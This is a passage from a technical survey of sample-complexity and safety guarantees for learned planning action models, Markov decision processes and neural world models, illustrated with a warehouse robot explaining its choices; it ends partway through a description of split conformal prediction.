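*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) scores learned models on syntactic and semantic precision. Syntactic precision is the share of the learned preconditions that are real. Semantic precision is the share of the actions the model permits, over a set of test states, that are actually possible. If pushing needs only the switch and the model also lists four irrelevant facts, its syntactic precision is 20% while its semantic precision is 100%. Mordoch and colleagues warn that the syntactic score alone can mislead, since an extra precondition may never stop a plan. This warning is sound for planning, but the syntactic score is the better one to check first when the question is whether "pushing needs p" is true.

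To judge a claim like "the push would have failed", a reader needs to know how often the model is right when it rules out an action. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 actions, of which 750 are possible, and the safe model permits 675 of these. It rules out the remaining 325 actions, 75 of them wrongly, so it is wrong about 23% of the actions it rules out even though it permits 90% of possible actions. The error rate could be higher for real questions, because Theorem 2 concerns problems like those in the log, and a foil is usually an action the operator chose not to take.

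### When the robot answers that no plan exists

Stern and Juba work out the same arithmetic for whole plans. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests to the warehouse robot are solvable, so the solvable share, μ, is 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the robot finds a plan for at least 810 of them on average. It answers "no plan exists" to the 100 unsolvable requests and to as many as 90 solvable ones, so up to 90 of 190 such answers, or 47%, are false.

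To keep this share below a chosen limit γ, the developer needs

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ) ≤ γ, which rearranges to ε ≤ γ(1 − μ) / (μ(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.05 and μ = 0.9, ε must be at most about 0.0058, and Theorem 2 then gives about 68,000 trajectories, seventeen times the original number. Stern and Juba print (1 + γ) in the denominator where the algebra gives (1 − γ). Their stricter version gives about 75,000 trajectories, so a developer who follows it still gets the desired guarantee.

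The result depends heavily on μ:

| Share of requests that are solvable | "No plan exists" false at ε = 0.1, at most | Trajectories to bring this down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | about 7,500 |
| 90% | 47% | about 68,000 |
| 99% | 91% | about 747,000 |

The answer "no plan exists" is therefore hardest to trust in a well-run warehouse, where nearly every request is feasible. The developer also needs to estimate μ, but cannot do so from the trajectories because they record only solved problems. If the operator who produced the log sometimes gave up on hard but solvable requests, μ refers only to the problems that this operator could solve, and the bound does not cover the others.

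If a robot searches the whole model and finds no plan, it can still truthfully make the weaker claim that no plan can be proved safe from the trajectories recorded so far. This follows because the model is the strongest safe one.

### What failures add

Stern and Juba contrast their own pessimistic learner with an optimistic one by Walsh and Littman (2008), which makes favourable assumptions about what actions need and do, acts on them, and corrects the model when an action fails. Walsh and Littman bound the number of failed interactions before the planner becomes both sound (its plans work) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists). The method suits a simulator, where a failed action does no harm, but not a surgical robot. It may also be slow, as Stern and Juba point to simple environments in which a learner that explores by trial must try exponentially many paths.

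A pessimistic model may rule out a possible push, while an optimistic one may allow an impossible push. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) covers both kinds of model by keeping a version space, an efficient representation of every action model consistent with the demonstrations. The most pessimistic model in that space is sound, meaning that it never permits a wrong step.

An explanation system can use the same idea to sort its answers. The push works if every model in the version space permits it, and fails if none does. If only some permit it, the data are not enough to tell whether the push works.

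For precondition lists, the second case has a simple test. It uses the candidate preconditions that survived all the successful pushes and hold in the state the supervisor asks about. If an earlier push failed in a state where all of these held, the push in question must fail too. If it would succeed, its true preconditions would all be among these candidates, so they would have held at the earlier push, which would have succeeded.

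Suppose the surviving candidate conditions for a push are "switch on", "lights on" and "door B open". Tonight the switch and lights are off and the door is open. The log contains a push that failed with the switch off, the lights on and the door open. The only candidate that holds tonight, "door B open", also held during that failure, so a push tonight would certainly fail. The switch was the only candidate that was false during the logged failure, which proves that pushing needs the switch on, assuming the readings are correct and the true rule is a plain list of required conditions. No number of successful pushes could have proved this, so a single well-chosen failure in a simulator can contribute more to an explanation than thousands of successful trajectories.

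Two recent methods learn action models by acting. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, which explores where its model is uncertain. It can learn effects that occur only under some condition or that apply to every object of a kind. In tests on standard planning problems and a Kinova robot arm, it needed fewer samples than earlier methods and led to better plans. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) extend online learning to numeric action models and report that the learned models suffice for most problems in the domains they studied.

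### Rules that apply to many objects

The 2017 algorithm treats "push crate 7" and "push crate 8" as unrelated actions. A warehouse with 50 crates and four doors would have 200 push actions, each with its own preconditions to learn. Juba and colleagues instead learn one lifted action, "push crate x through door y", whose preconditions and effects refer to x and y. Pushing any crate then provides evidence about pushing every other crate, and the number of trajectories needed no longer depends on the number of objects.

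With probability at least 1 − δ, the lifted learner misses at most a share ε of solvable problems if it has

m ≥ (2 ln 3 · L + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trajectories. L counts the ways of filling the places in each relation, such as "truck at location", with the parameters of each action. In a small delivery example with two relations and three actions, L is 6, and ε = δ = 0.05 gives 324 trajectories.

In practice, the learner needed far fewer trajectories. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from a planning competition and stopped as soon as the learned model matched the real one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and the twelfth needed two. In a floor-painting puzzle, the learner used 16 individual steps, while FAMA, an earlier algorithm without a safety guarantee, used 52. These results suggest that superfluous preconditions can disappear quickly when trajectories are varied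 and the readings are perfect. But the experimenters could see when to stop because they knew the real model. A developer who has no such model of a warehouse can't tell whether the list of preconditions is final. Lifting also can't remove a superfluous precondition such as "aisle lights on" if the lights were on during every push of every crate.

The theorem assumes that the parameters of an action always refer to different objects. Suppose a robot performs "compare x with y" with crate 7 as both x and y, and crate 7 gets marked. The mark could be an effect on x, on y or on both. An extended version of the algorithm stays safe by allowing the action only where its effects are certain, but the model it produces can be exponentially large.

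Juba and colleagues also relax the plain-list assumption. They allow the true rule to be a list of clauses with at most k facts each, such as "switch on or override held". The learner can start with all such clauses as candidates and strike them out in the same way. This raises the main term of the bound to the power k.

### Rules about numbers

Many real conditions involve quantities. For example, a push may work only if a crate's weight x is at most the force y that the motor can currently supply. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can learn a condition like x ≤ y with a PAC guarantee if the only prior assumption is that the condition is a linear inequality in two variables. Their proof converts a safe learner into a method for learning from positive examples alone, and earlier work had already established the limits of such learning.

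To see why, suppose that each successful push is plotted as a point (x, y) and that all the points lie on a circle well inside the permitted region. For any new point on the circle, a straight line separates it from all the recorded ones. The data are consistent with that line being the true limit, so a safe learner has to reject the new point, however many pushes have been recorded. A learner may do well on other distributions, but a PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution. The same problem arises with a choice between two thresholds, such as "lighter than 5 kg or heavier than 50 kg". The richest class that Mordoch and colleagues list as learnable consists of boxes, in which each quantity has its own fixed lower and upper limits.

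Their algorithm, N-SAM, therefore guarantees safety but does not bound how many trajectories it needs. It assumes that the true numeric conditions are linear inequalities, which makes the permitted region convex, meaning that any point between two permitted points is also permitted. N-SAM accepts exactly the convex hull of the observed points, the smallest convex region that contains them, and it learns numeric effects by linear regression. With n quantities, it needs at least n + 1 observations that do not all lie in a lower-dimensional slice before it permits an action. An improved version, N-SAM*, works within the slice and can permit an action after a single observation. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe algorithm can permit the action in more states than N-SAM* does, given the same data.

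The resulting preconditions can be useless as explanations. In one planning problem, an action moves a worker between adjacent farms, and its only numeric requirement is that the first farm has at least one worker. In all three recorded moves, the second farm was empty. N-SAM* therefore learns that the second farm must have zero workers, along with inequalities that combine the number of workers at the first farm with the running cost of the plan. If a robot using this model were asked why it did not send a worker to a farm that already had some, it would answer that the farm had to be empty, which the rules do not require.

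### Actions that sometimes fail

When an action's effects are random, as when a push sometimes slips, the learner can't conclude from one push that a fact absent afterward is not an effect of pushing. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) observe that strict safety then can't be guaranteed. Their algorithm, SAM+, instead computes an interval for the probability of each possible effect, using only the n trials of the action in which the fact was not already true. If the effect occurred in any of these trials, the interval is the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/δ′) / (2n)). If it never occurred, the interval runs from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n. Setting δ′ = δ/(2FA), where F is the number of facts and A is the number of actions, makes all the intervals correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

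For the robot, δ = 0.05 gives δ′ = 0.000125. If a push moved the crate in 80 of 100 trials, the true probability lies between 58% and 100%, and 10,000 trials with the same frequency narrow the range to about 78–82%. If none of 100 pushes knocked the crate over, the probability that a push does so is at most 9%. An explanation such as "pushing was too risky" can include such an interval. The preconditions still come from the intersection of earlier states, so they can be as superfluous as before.

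SAM+ also assumes that, given the state before the action, each fact changes independently of the others. Without such an assumption, a model of 20 facts and 10 actions would need about 11 trillion probabilities. But a slip usually affects several facts together, since the crate stays where it was and the doorway stays blocked. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) instead assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes, such as a push working or slipping, and that each outcome may change any number of facts. Its algorithm needs only polynomially many samples and computing steps if the number of outcomes per action has a fixed limit. The algorithm permits an action only in states where its model of the outcomes is accurate, and with high probability the learned model still allows plans for the usual goals.

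### Hidden facts and noisy readings

All these proofs assume that the learner sees every fact correctly. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) gives two algorithms that remain safe when some facts are missing from the record, along with the number of samples each needs to be complete with high probability. In experiments, the algorithms often outperformed FAMA. Safety again makes explanations worse, because observing a push cannot rule out a candidate precondition whose value was not recorded. Facts that sensors often miss therefore tend to stay on the list longest.

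*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) uses a version-space algorithm called SLAF, which tracks every transition model still possible after each partial observation. For actions without conditional effects, SLAF runs in polynomial time if the preconditions are already known and the learner can observe failures, or if every action succeeds, as in an expert's demonstration or the successful logs above.

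Wrong readings are harder to handle than missing ones. Juba and colleagues expect that their method can tolerate random errors if every fact has the same error rate or if the rates are known, but the model is then safe only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the environment is random, they argue that safe learning appears to be impossible, because the learner cannot distinguish a true precondition that its sensors sometimes misread from an irrelevant fact that usually accompanies success. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which learns action models from images, represents uncertainty about what an action does separately from uncertainty about what the images show. An explanation needs both, since "the push failed because the switch was off" can be wrong about whether the push requires the switch to be on or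 about whether the switch was off.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) goes further and lets a foundation model, a large pretrained network, invent the facts themselves. The paper bounds the probability of a "missed feasible" event, in which the real robot can do something that is impossible under the learned model. This bound counts individual steps, whereas Theorem 2 counts whole trajectories and requires only those to be independent of one another. Because a step can depend on earlier steps in the same episode, the *SkillWrapper* bound adds a term for the dependence between steps some distance apart. That term is multiplied by the number of candidate models, which is at least 3^200 if 10 actions can each require any combination of 20 facts, so the bound is informative only if the dependence between distant steps is almost zero.

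## Guarantees for learned probabilistic models

If a supervisor asks a robot why it didn't push a crate, the robot might answer, "I carried the crate because a push gets it through the door only 70% of the time." The robot has to estimate that probability from trials. A learned MDP contains one such estimate for every state, action and possible next state. Bounding the error of a single estimate is routine, but it is much harder to bound the error of an answer that combines thousands of them, and for some questions about long-run behavior it is impossible without further assumptions.

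### From one transition to all of them

Suppose the robot tries the same push n times from the same state and notes how often the crate moves. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share is within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 18,445 trials, compared with 185 for ε = 0.1. The number of trials grows with 1/ε², whereas the number of samples for a precondition list grew only with 1/ε. One contrary sample can refute a precondition list, but it takes more than one push to refute the claim that pushes work 70% of the time.

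Hoeffding's formula gives enough trials for the worst case, a probability of one half. Massart's inequality uses the observed frequency, so it requires far fewer trials when an outcome is rare or nearly certain. If about 2% of pushes knock the crate over, 1,915 trials are enough for the same ε and δ.

To make every estimate in the model accurate at once, the developer divides δ among them. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, give each transition the share δ · p_min / K. Here K is the number of state–action pairs, and p_min is a lower limit on the probability of any outcome that can happen at all. No action can have more than 1/p_min outcomes, so the shares add up to at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.01, Hoeffding's formula gives these numbers for an accuracy of ±0.01:

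| Estimates that must all be accurate | Share of δ for each | Trials per state and action | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transition | 0.05 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
| 500 states, 10 actions | 1 in 10 million | 84,057 | about 420 million |
| All 2^20 states, 10 actions | 1 in 21 billion | 122,298 | about 1.3 trillion |

Dividing δ among a billion transitions multiplies the number of trials per action by less than seven. The total number of trials is large because they must be repeated in every state. A developer can reduce the total by assuming more structure, as SAM+ does when it treats each fact as changing independently, or by concentrating on the states that matter for one question.

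Ashok and colleagues work with whatever interval they can get from the available data. In one of their examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5, and five trials give one success and four failures. At an error probability of 0.1, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the goal has a probability of at most 0.68. Five trials are enough for a cautious explanation that relies only on this upper limit. After 500 trials, the margin is below 0.05.

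### How errors grow over a plan

Imagine running the warehouse and the learned model side by side, from the same state and with the same plan. Suppose that for every state and action, the total variation distance between the real and the predicted next-state distributions is at most ε. The two random draws can then be matched up so that both land in the same state with probability at least 1 − ε. Mathematicians call this a coupling. The two runs stay identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, so the probability of any event during those steps differs between the warehouse and the model by at most

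1 − (1 − ε)^H.

With an error of 1% per step, the bound is 9.6% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. It can't be improved without further information. For example, if the real robot never drops the crate but the model gives it a 1% chance of doing so at each step, the model predicts a drop in 63% of 100-step journeys. Errors often cancel in practice, but the guarantee must hold even when they don't.

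To keep the error of a 100-step plan below 5%, the developer needs a one-step error of at most 0.051%. For a push with two outcomes, Hoeffding's formula then gives about seven million trials in each state, compared with 18,445 for a one-step error of 1%.

An explanation that compares a plan with a foil has to allow for error in both. Suppose the model predicts that carrying succeeds 90% of the time and pushing 70%, and each plan takes 10 steps. With a 1% error per step, the two predictions could be wrong by 9.6 points each, or about 19 in total. This is less than the 20-point gap between them, so carrying is still certain to be better. With 12 steps each, the possible errors add up to 22.7 points, and the guarantee no longer shows which plan is better.

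Reinforcement learning usually measures a plan by its reward instead. The simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, bounds the resulting error in value. It compares two MDPs with the same states and actions while the agent follows one fixed policy in both. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and all rewards lie between 0 and R_max. If the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R and its next-state distributions by at most ε_P in total variation, for every state and action, then in a common modern form

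|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where V is the policy's expected discounted reward in the real system and V̂ is the model's prediction.

The squared term makes the bound weak when future rewards count heavily. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and exact rewards, no policy can earn more than 100. The lemma allows an error of 99 for ε_P = 0.01 and 198 for ε_P = 0.02, so the second bound rules nothing out. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out this weakness at commonly used discount factors and proves the tightest possible version. Applying the coupling argument to each future reward gives limits of about 50 and 66 in these two cases. Both limits rule out some errors, but they are still far too wide to support an explanation such as "this route was quicker".

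All these bounds require the one-step error to be small in every state that the plan or the foil can reach, so a low average error over a log of ordinary shifts isn't enough.

### When accurate steps say nothing about the outcome

Some questions, such as "would the crate have reached the bay eventually?", have no fixed number of steps. Suppose a robot waits at a jammed conveyor. At each step, the jam clears with probability 0.0005, the conveyor breaks down with probability 0.0005, and otherwise nothing changes. The robot eventually succeeds with probability 0.5.

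Even if a model estimates both probabilities to within ±0.0005, the robot's long-run probability of success could still be anything from 0 to 1. The estimates allow a clearing probability of 0 with a breakdown probability of 0.001, in which case the robot never succeeds, and they also allow the reverse, in which case it always does. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating either probability this accurately takes about 7.4 million observed steps.

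The data support a much better estimate than this suggests. In 7.4 million steps, the waiting ends about 7,400 times, and about half of these endings are successes. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the endings alone puts the long-run success rate within 1.6 percentage points of the observed share. The long-run success rate depends on the ratio of two small probabilities, so the developer should estimate that ratio directly instead of bounding the absolute error on each probability.

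### Bounds that cover whole behaviours

Once the robot's policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities and there are no actions to choose. Learning theory provides global bounds for such chains, which limit the error in the estimated probability of a whole behaviour. The number of behaviours one learned chain can cover depends on the language used to describe them.

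The easiest case is a single property known beforehand, such as "the robot breaks down before it returns to its charging station". The developer records runs that start at the station and end with a return or a breakdown, then sets each transition probability to its observed frequency. The resulting chain's breakdown probability equals the share of recorded runs that ended in a breakdown, even if the runs contain loops. Learning a chain for this property therefore takes no more runs than estimating the breakdown probability directly, regardless of the number of states. Estimating it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes at most 18,445 runs.

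At the other extreme, no finite sample yields a chain that is accurate for every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing what happens along a run. Suppose a push works 80% of the time in the warehouse but 80.1% of the time in the model. Then the statement "fewer than 80.05% of the first 100 million pushes work" is almost certainly true in the warehouse and almost certainly false in the model. Any smaller error in a transition probability would produce the same kind of disagreement over a long enough run.

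Computation tree logic (CTL) is a more limited way to describe behaviour, and one guarantee can cover all its formulas. Every CTL property of a run reduces to the form "the run reaches a state in set B, and passes only through states in set A until then". For example, the crate reaches the bay without the robot entering the blocked aisle. Such properties can refer to an unlimited future, but they cannot count slips. The guarantee requires the developer to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

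The method first has to deal with transitions that are possible but absent from the data. If none of 100 pushes knocked the crate over, the observed frequency is zero, and a chain with that zero predicts that the crate never falls, even in a million pushes. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small number α to the count of every possible outcome:

estimated probability = (count of the outcome + α) / (number of trials + kα),

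where k is the number of possible outcomes. With three outcomes and α = 1, the estimate for a fall is 1/103, or just under 1%. Smoothing distorts the other estimates a little, so the method chooses α for each state such that the distortion is at most a tenth of the statistical error.

It then measures how slowly the chain reaches a decision. For a goal such as "the crate reaches the bay", take all the states from which the goal is still possible but not yet reached. The conditioning, written Cond, is the smallest probability, over these states, of leaving this undecided group within ℓ steps. If the errors in the transition probabilities out of each state add up to at most η, the error in the probability of reaching the goal is below

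ℓ · η / Cond.

At the jammed conveyor, the chance of leaving in one step is 0.001, so keeping the error in the answer to at most 5% requires an η of at most 0.00005. In examples like this, the bound is only twice the true error. The learner can also compute Cond from the learned chain, so it can calculate how much more data it needs without knowing the true probabilities.

In tests on five small systems, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing accuracy for all CTL formulas took more observed steps than guaranteeing it for one time-to-failure property. On four of the systems, it took 4.3 to 7 times as many. The largest had 200 states and 40,000 transitions. The fifth system modelled nine components that fail and get repaired. The full CTL version took so many steps there that the experimenters ran it only once, because the learner had to make many visits to the very rare state in which all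 nine components had failed. The time-to-failure property concerned only the chance of reaching that state, and enough runs without a visit show that this chance is extremely small. An explanation system faces the same difficulty of learning about rare states when a supervisor asks what would have happened after an unusual breakdown.

The bounds were moderately conservative. In 1,000 repetitions on each of two three-state systems, the learned failure probability was within 0.1 of the true value 999 times for one system and 995 times for the other, while the guarantee required at least 950. For models with millions or billions of states, learning for all of CTL was infeasible, but learning for a single property worked. The latter needs at most about 38,000 runs when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

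### Checking the best available plan

A supervisor may also ask whether the robot could have done better with a different plan. Ashok and colleagues use statistical model checking to estimate the highest probability with which any policy can reach a goal in an unknown MDP, with no limit on the number of steps.

Their algorithm simulates the system, counts how often each action leads to each next state, and subtracts the Hoeffding margin from each observed frequency. The subtracted probability could belong to any next state, so the algorithm assumes it all leads to failure when computing a lower bound on the chance of success, and to the goal when computing an upper bound. It then works back from the goal through all the states it has seen, choosing the best action in each. This gives an interval for the best achievable probability of success. The user can stop the algorithm at any time and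 keep the current interval.

If the robot keeps circling through the same few states, the algorithm has to determine whether the robot can ever leave them. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, the chance of missing an existing exit in n trials of the action that leads to it is at most (1 − p_min)^n. For p_min = 0.01 and an allowed error of one in ten million, the algorithm can declare the loop closed after 1,604 trials of each action with no exit observed. This step depends on p_min being a true lower bound. If the exit's real probability is 0.0001, the chance of missing it in 1,604 trials is 85%.

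Ashok and colleagues tested two levels of prior knowledge. In the black-box setting, the algorithm knows p_min and the available actions. In the grey-box setting, it also knows how many possible next states each action has, so it can tell when it has seen them all. They ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 models, some of which were games with an opponent:

| Width of the final interval | Grey box | Black box |
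|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 15 models | 2 models |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 model | 4 models |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | none | 5 models |
| 1 (no information) | none | 5 models |

For a wireless network model with 2,954 states, the grey-box interval shrank to a point, while the black-box interval was still 0.87 wide, even though both versions had visited every state. A developer who can list the possible outcomes of each action, as the designer of a warehouse robot often can, therefore gains far more than one who only collects data for longer. The black-box results were still a large advance over an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee, which would have needed about 10^338 steps before its first update on a model with just 272 states.

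The foil needs its own interval, separate from the one for the best plan. More simulations go to actions that look promising, so a foil such as pushing may get few trials and a wide interval. A wide interval can still be enough for a comparison. If carrying succeeds at least 90% of the time and pushing succeeds between 0% and 60% of the time, the claim "carrying was more likely to work" is well supported, but "a push works 30% of the time" is not.

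### What must be known for an unlimited future

No algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for unlimited horizons in general without extra information such as p_min or a list of outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly to learn the probability that heads ever comes up. That probability is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none. Any finite run of tails fits both a coin that can't land heads and a coin whose chance of heads is extremely small, so a run of tails can't settle which answer is right, however long it is.

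Several kinds of extra knowledge restore one.

- **A deadline or a discount.** If only the first H steps count, an outcome too rare to appear in the data can add only a limited amount to the error. Discounting has the same effect because distant steps hardly matter.
- **A minimum probability.** With p_min, enough tails in a row show that heads is impossible, up to the failure probability.
- **The possible outcomes.** Someone who knows that the coin has a heads side knows at once that heads will eventually come up. But this knowledge does not limit the number of samples in advance, since the jammed conveyor needs more of them the more slowly it changes.
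- **A speed of convergence.** The mixing time measures how quickly a system settles into its long-run behaviour, and a known limit on it allows the learner to extrapolate from finite runs. It is as hard to compute as the answer itself.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) take a related approach to omega-regular objectives, which include everything expressible in LTL, such as "keep returning to the charging station forever". Their algorithm's sample bound depends on the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy converges to satisfying the objective. This is consistent with the impossibility result for LTL, which concerns a single chain that must be accurate for every formula, because their algorithm learns a policy for one objective chosen beforehand.

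*Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) addresses the yes-or-no question of whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. For an unlimited horizon, the algorithm checks the claim and its negation together to find a time at which it can cut the runs short. The method assumes that the best achievable probability is not exactly equal to the threshold, because more samples would then never settle the question. A robot that reports "no plan has a 90% chance of success" faces this problem when the best plan's chance is almost exactly 90%.

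All these methods also assume that the learner can observe the system's state. For MDPs with hidden states, questions about an unlimited future are undecidable in general, even if the structure is known.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Most of these algorithms collect data, compute an interval, and collect more data if the interval is too wide, which can invalidate the guarantee.

Suppose a developer wants to show that pushes work less than 70% of the time. After every trial she computes a 95% Hoeffding interval, and she stops as soon as the whole interval lies below 70%. If the true probability is exactly 70%, the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the fluctuations of averages, implies that she is certain to stop eventually, with an interval that excludes the true value. The 95% guarantee for each interval assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance, but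 here it depended on the results. The held-out test has the same weakness, which is why its number of cases had to be fixed beforehand.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most earlier algorithms of this kind, including the one for omega-regular objectives, use the whole of δ again in every round. This invalidates their correctness proofs, so a builder who cites such a guarantee in an explanation is relying on a flawed proof. The algorithms' answers may still have been right. The researchers could not find a case in which existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, because the inequality seems conservative enough to compensate for the mistake.

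A sound remedy is to spread δ over the rounds. Ashok and colleagues allow δ/2 for the first round, δ/4 for the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. According to Kueffner and colleagues, however, the program that Ashok's group published had a bug that distributed the confidence incorrectly, so the interval widths reported in 2019 should be treated with some caution.

Spreading δ over several looks widens the intervals, and more frequent looks widen them more. Suppose the developer sets δ = 0.05 and gives the i-th look a share proportional to 1/i². After 12,800 trials, the margin is ±0.012 with a single planned look, ±0.018 if she looks after 100, 200, 400 trials and so on, and ±0.030 if she looks after every trial.

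Confidence sequences avoid most of this loss. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct, at every sample size at once, with probability 95%, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at each sample size taken separately. The developer can therefore look whenever she likes and stop for any reason. The simple method above treats each look as a separate experiment, but confidence sequences use the overlap between looks, since the data at 200 trials include the data at 100. Their margins shrink about as fast as if the developer looked only when the number of trials doubled, even though the guarantee covers every trial.

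One way to build a confidence sequence is to test every candidate value of the probability as the data arrive. Each candidate has a running score that measures how much better predictions based on earlier trials fit the outcomes than predictions based on the candidate value. If the candidate is true, the chance that its score ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The learner drops each candidate whose score exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining candidates form the current interval. ValueTest, the best-performing method of Kueffner and colleagues, applies such a test to the whole distribution over next states. It then finds the highest and lowest chances of success that the remaining distributions allow, without computing a separate interval for each transition.

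In experiments with 20 methods on 16 models, each method's score was how many times more samples it needed than the best method on the same model. The corrected 2019 algorithm averaged 50 and ValueTest averaged 1.3, so ValueTest needed about 38 times fewer samples. Part of this gain comes from better settings and sharper intervals, since the best version of the old round-by-round procedure scored 5.9. These experiments used the grey-box setting, but the black-box case reduces to it if the learner first uses part of δ to find out which outcomes are possible.

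For explanations, the main benefit of a confidence sequence is that a robot that keeps learning can answer questions at any moment, without scheduling in advance when to look at the data. At each moment, the sequence also provides the set of models still consistent with the data, and the robot can check an explanation against that set.

### A good policy does not imply a good model

The bounds on transitions guarantee the model's accuracy, whereas the usual PAC guarantees in reinforcement learning cover only the policy's reward. A guarantee on the model also gives a guarantee on the policy. If the model predicts the value of every policy to within x, the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2x worse than the true optimum. But a guarantee on the policy does not ensure that the model is accurate. Suppose carrying the crate works 95% of the time and pushing it works 60%, but the model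 estimates 20% for pushing. The robot's policy of carrying the crate is optimal, but the explanation "a push works only one time in five" is badly wrong.

Policy guarantees can still be expensive. Steier gives the best possible rate for an MDP whose states the learner simply lists: up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

S · A · H³ / ε²

episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. For 500 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a tolerance of 5 out of a maximum reward of 100, this comes to about 200 million episodes before constants and logarithms.

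Steier reads nearly all such results as a product of factors for coverage, structure, the horizon, 1/ε² and log(1/δ), which he offers as a heuristic for finding the bottleneck, not a theorem. Coverage describes how well the data represent the states that the target policy visits. It is often the limiting factor when the robot has only an old log, but not when it can explore freely. The usual measure, the concentrability coefficient, is roughly the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes an action in some state and how often that action appears in the log for that state. If the target policy pushes in a certain aisle 1,000 times as often as the log records, the coefficient is 1,000 and the number of samples needed grows accordingly. If the log contains no such push, the coefficient is infinite, and more data of the same kind don't help.

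The target policy in these theorems is normally the best one, so a log can cover it well and contain almost nothing about the foil. The standard methods for learning from logs make this problem worse because they are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions with little data so that the robot avoids unexpectedly bad outcomes. This is sensible for choosing actions, but a supervisor who hears "I expected the push to do badly" may mistake a lack of data for evidence against pushing. The explanation should be based on the interval for the push, not on the pessimistic estimate alone.

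Reward-free exploration comes closer to what an explainer needs. The robot gathers data before anyone specifies a task, and the data supports near-optimal planning for any reward. When the states can be listed individually, this increases the number of samples needed by a factor of S, the number of states. A question such as "what if speed had mattered less than safety?" changes the reward, and the explainer can answer it from the same data without new trials.

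When the system has structure, a smaller factor can replace S · A. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes suffice, regardless of the number of states. Steier warns against applying this bound to features taken from an arbitrary neural network, because nothing ensures that the true system is linear in them. He suggests fitting the values of states on data from random actions, then checking on fresh data whether each state's value matches the reward plus the value of the next state. If the mismatch grows with the length of the plan, the linear assumption is wrong and the bound does not apply.

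## Testing neural world models when learning bounds are too weak

Many robots predict the results of their actions with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In principle, the bound for a finite class applies to networks because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln |H| is about 22 million. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 444 million samples. Even so, a network with a million weights is tiny by current standards. The bound is this loose because it counts every setting, including the vast majority that training would never reach. Networks often predict well after far fewer samples, but the bound does not guarantee this.

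### When the form of the motion is known

Theory gives much stronger guarantees if the developer knows the form of the system and only has to estimate its coefficients. In a linear dynamical system, the next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where x lists the d numbers that describe the state, u lists the p control inputs, and A and B are fixed tables of coefficients. For a sliding crate, x could be its position and speed, and u the force of the push.

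Suppose an experimenter can start the system in any state she likes. She sets one of the d + p numbers to a value c and the rest to zero, records the next state, and repeats this m times. The average result divided by c estimates one column of coefficients. If the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and independent between repeats, the union bound gives a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every coefficient is within

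(σ/c) · √(2 ln(2d(d + p)/δ) / m)

of its true value. For the crate, with σ/c = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100 repeats for each of the three numbers, the margin is 0.033.

This result requires exact measurements, a freely chosen starting state and a linear system. System identification, the engineering field that fits models of motion to measurements, also has finite-sample bounds for a single long run of a stable system, provided the inputs vary enough. The argument extends to nonlinear systems whose next state is a weighted sum of known functions, such as the square of the speed, but not to a network that learns those functions itself. Where it applies, it suits explanation unusually well because it bounds the coefficients as well as the predictions. For example, the sign of one coefficient determines whether a harder push would have moved the crate further.

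### An interval from past errors

When the form is unknown, a developer can leave the network as it is and measure its errors on fresh cases, as in the held-out test. Split conformal prediction uses those errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Suppose a network predicts how far a push will move the crate, and the developer accepts an interval that misses the true distance one time in ten (ε = 0.1).

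1. She trains the network and then stops changing it.
2. She runs 19 fresh pushes and records how far each prediction was off.
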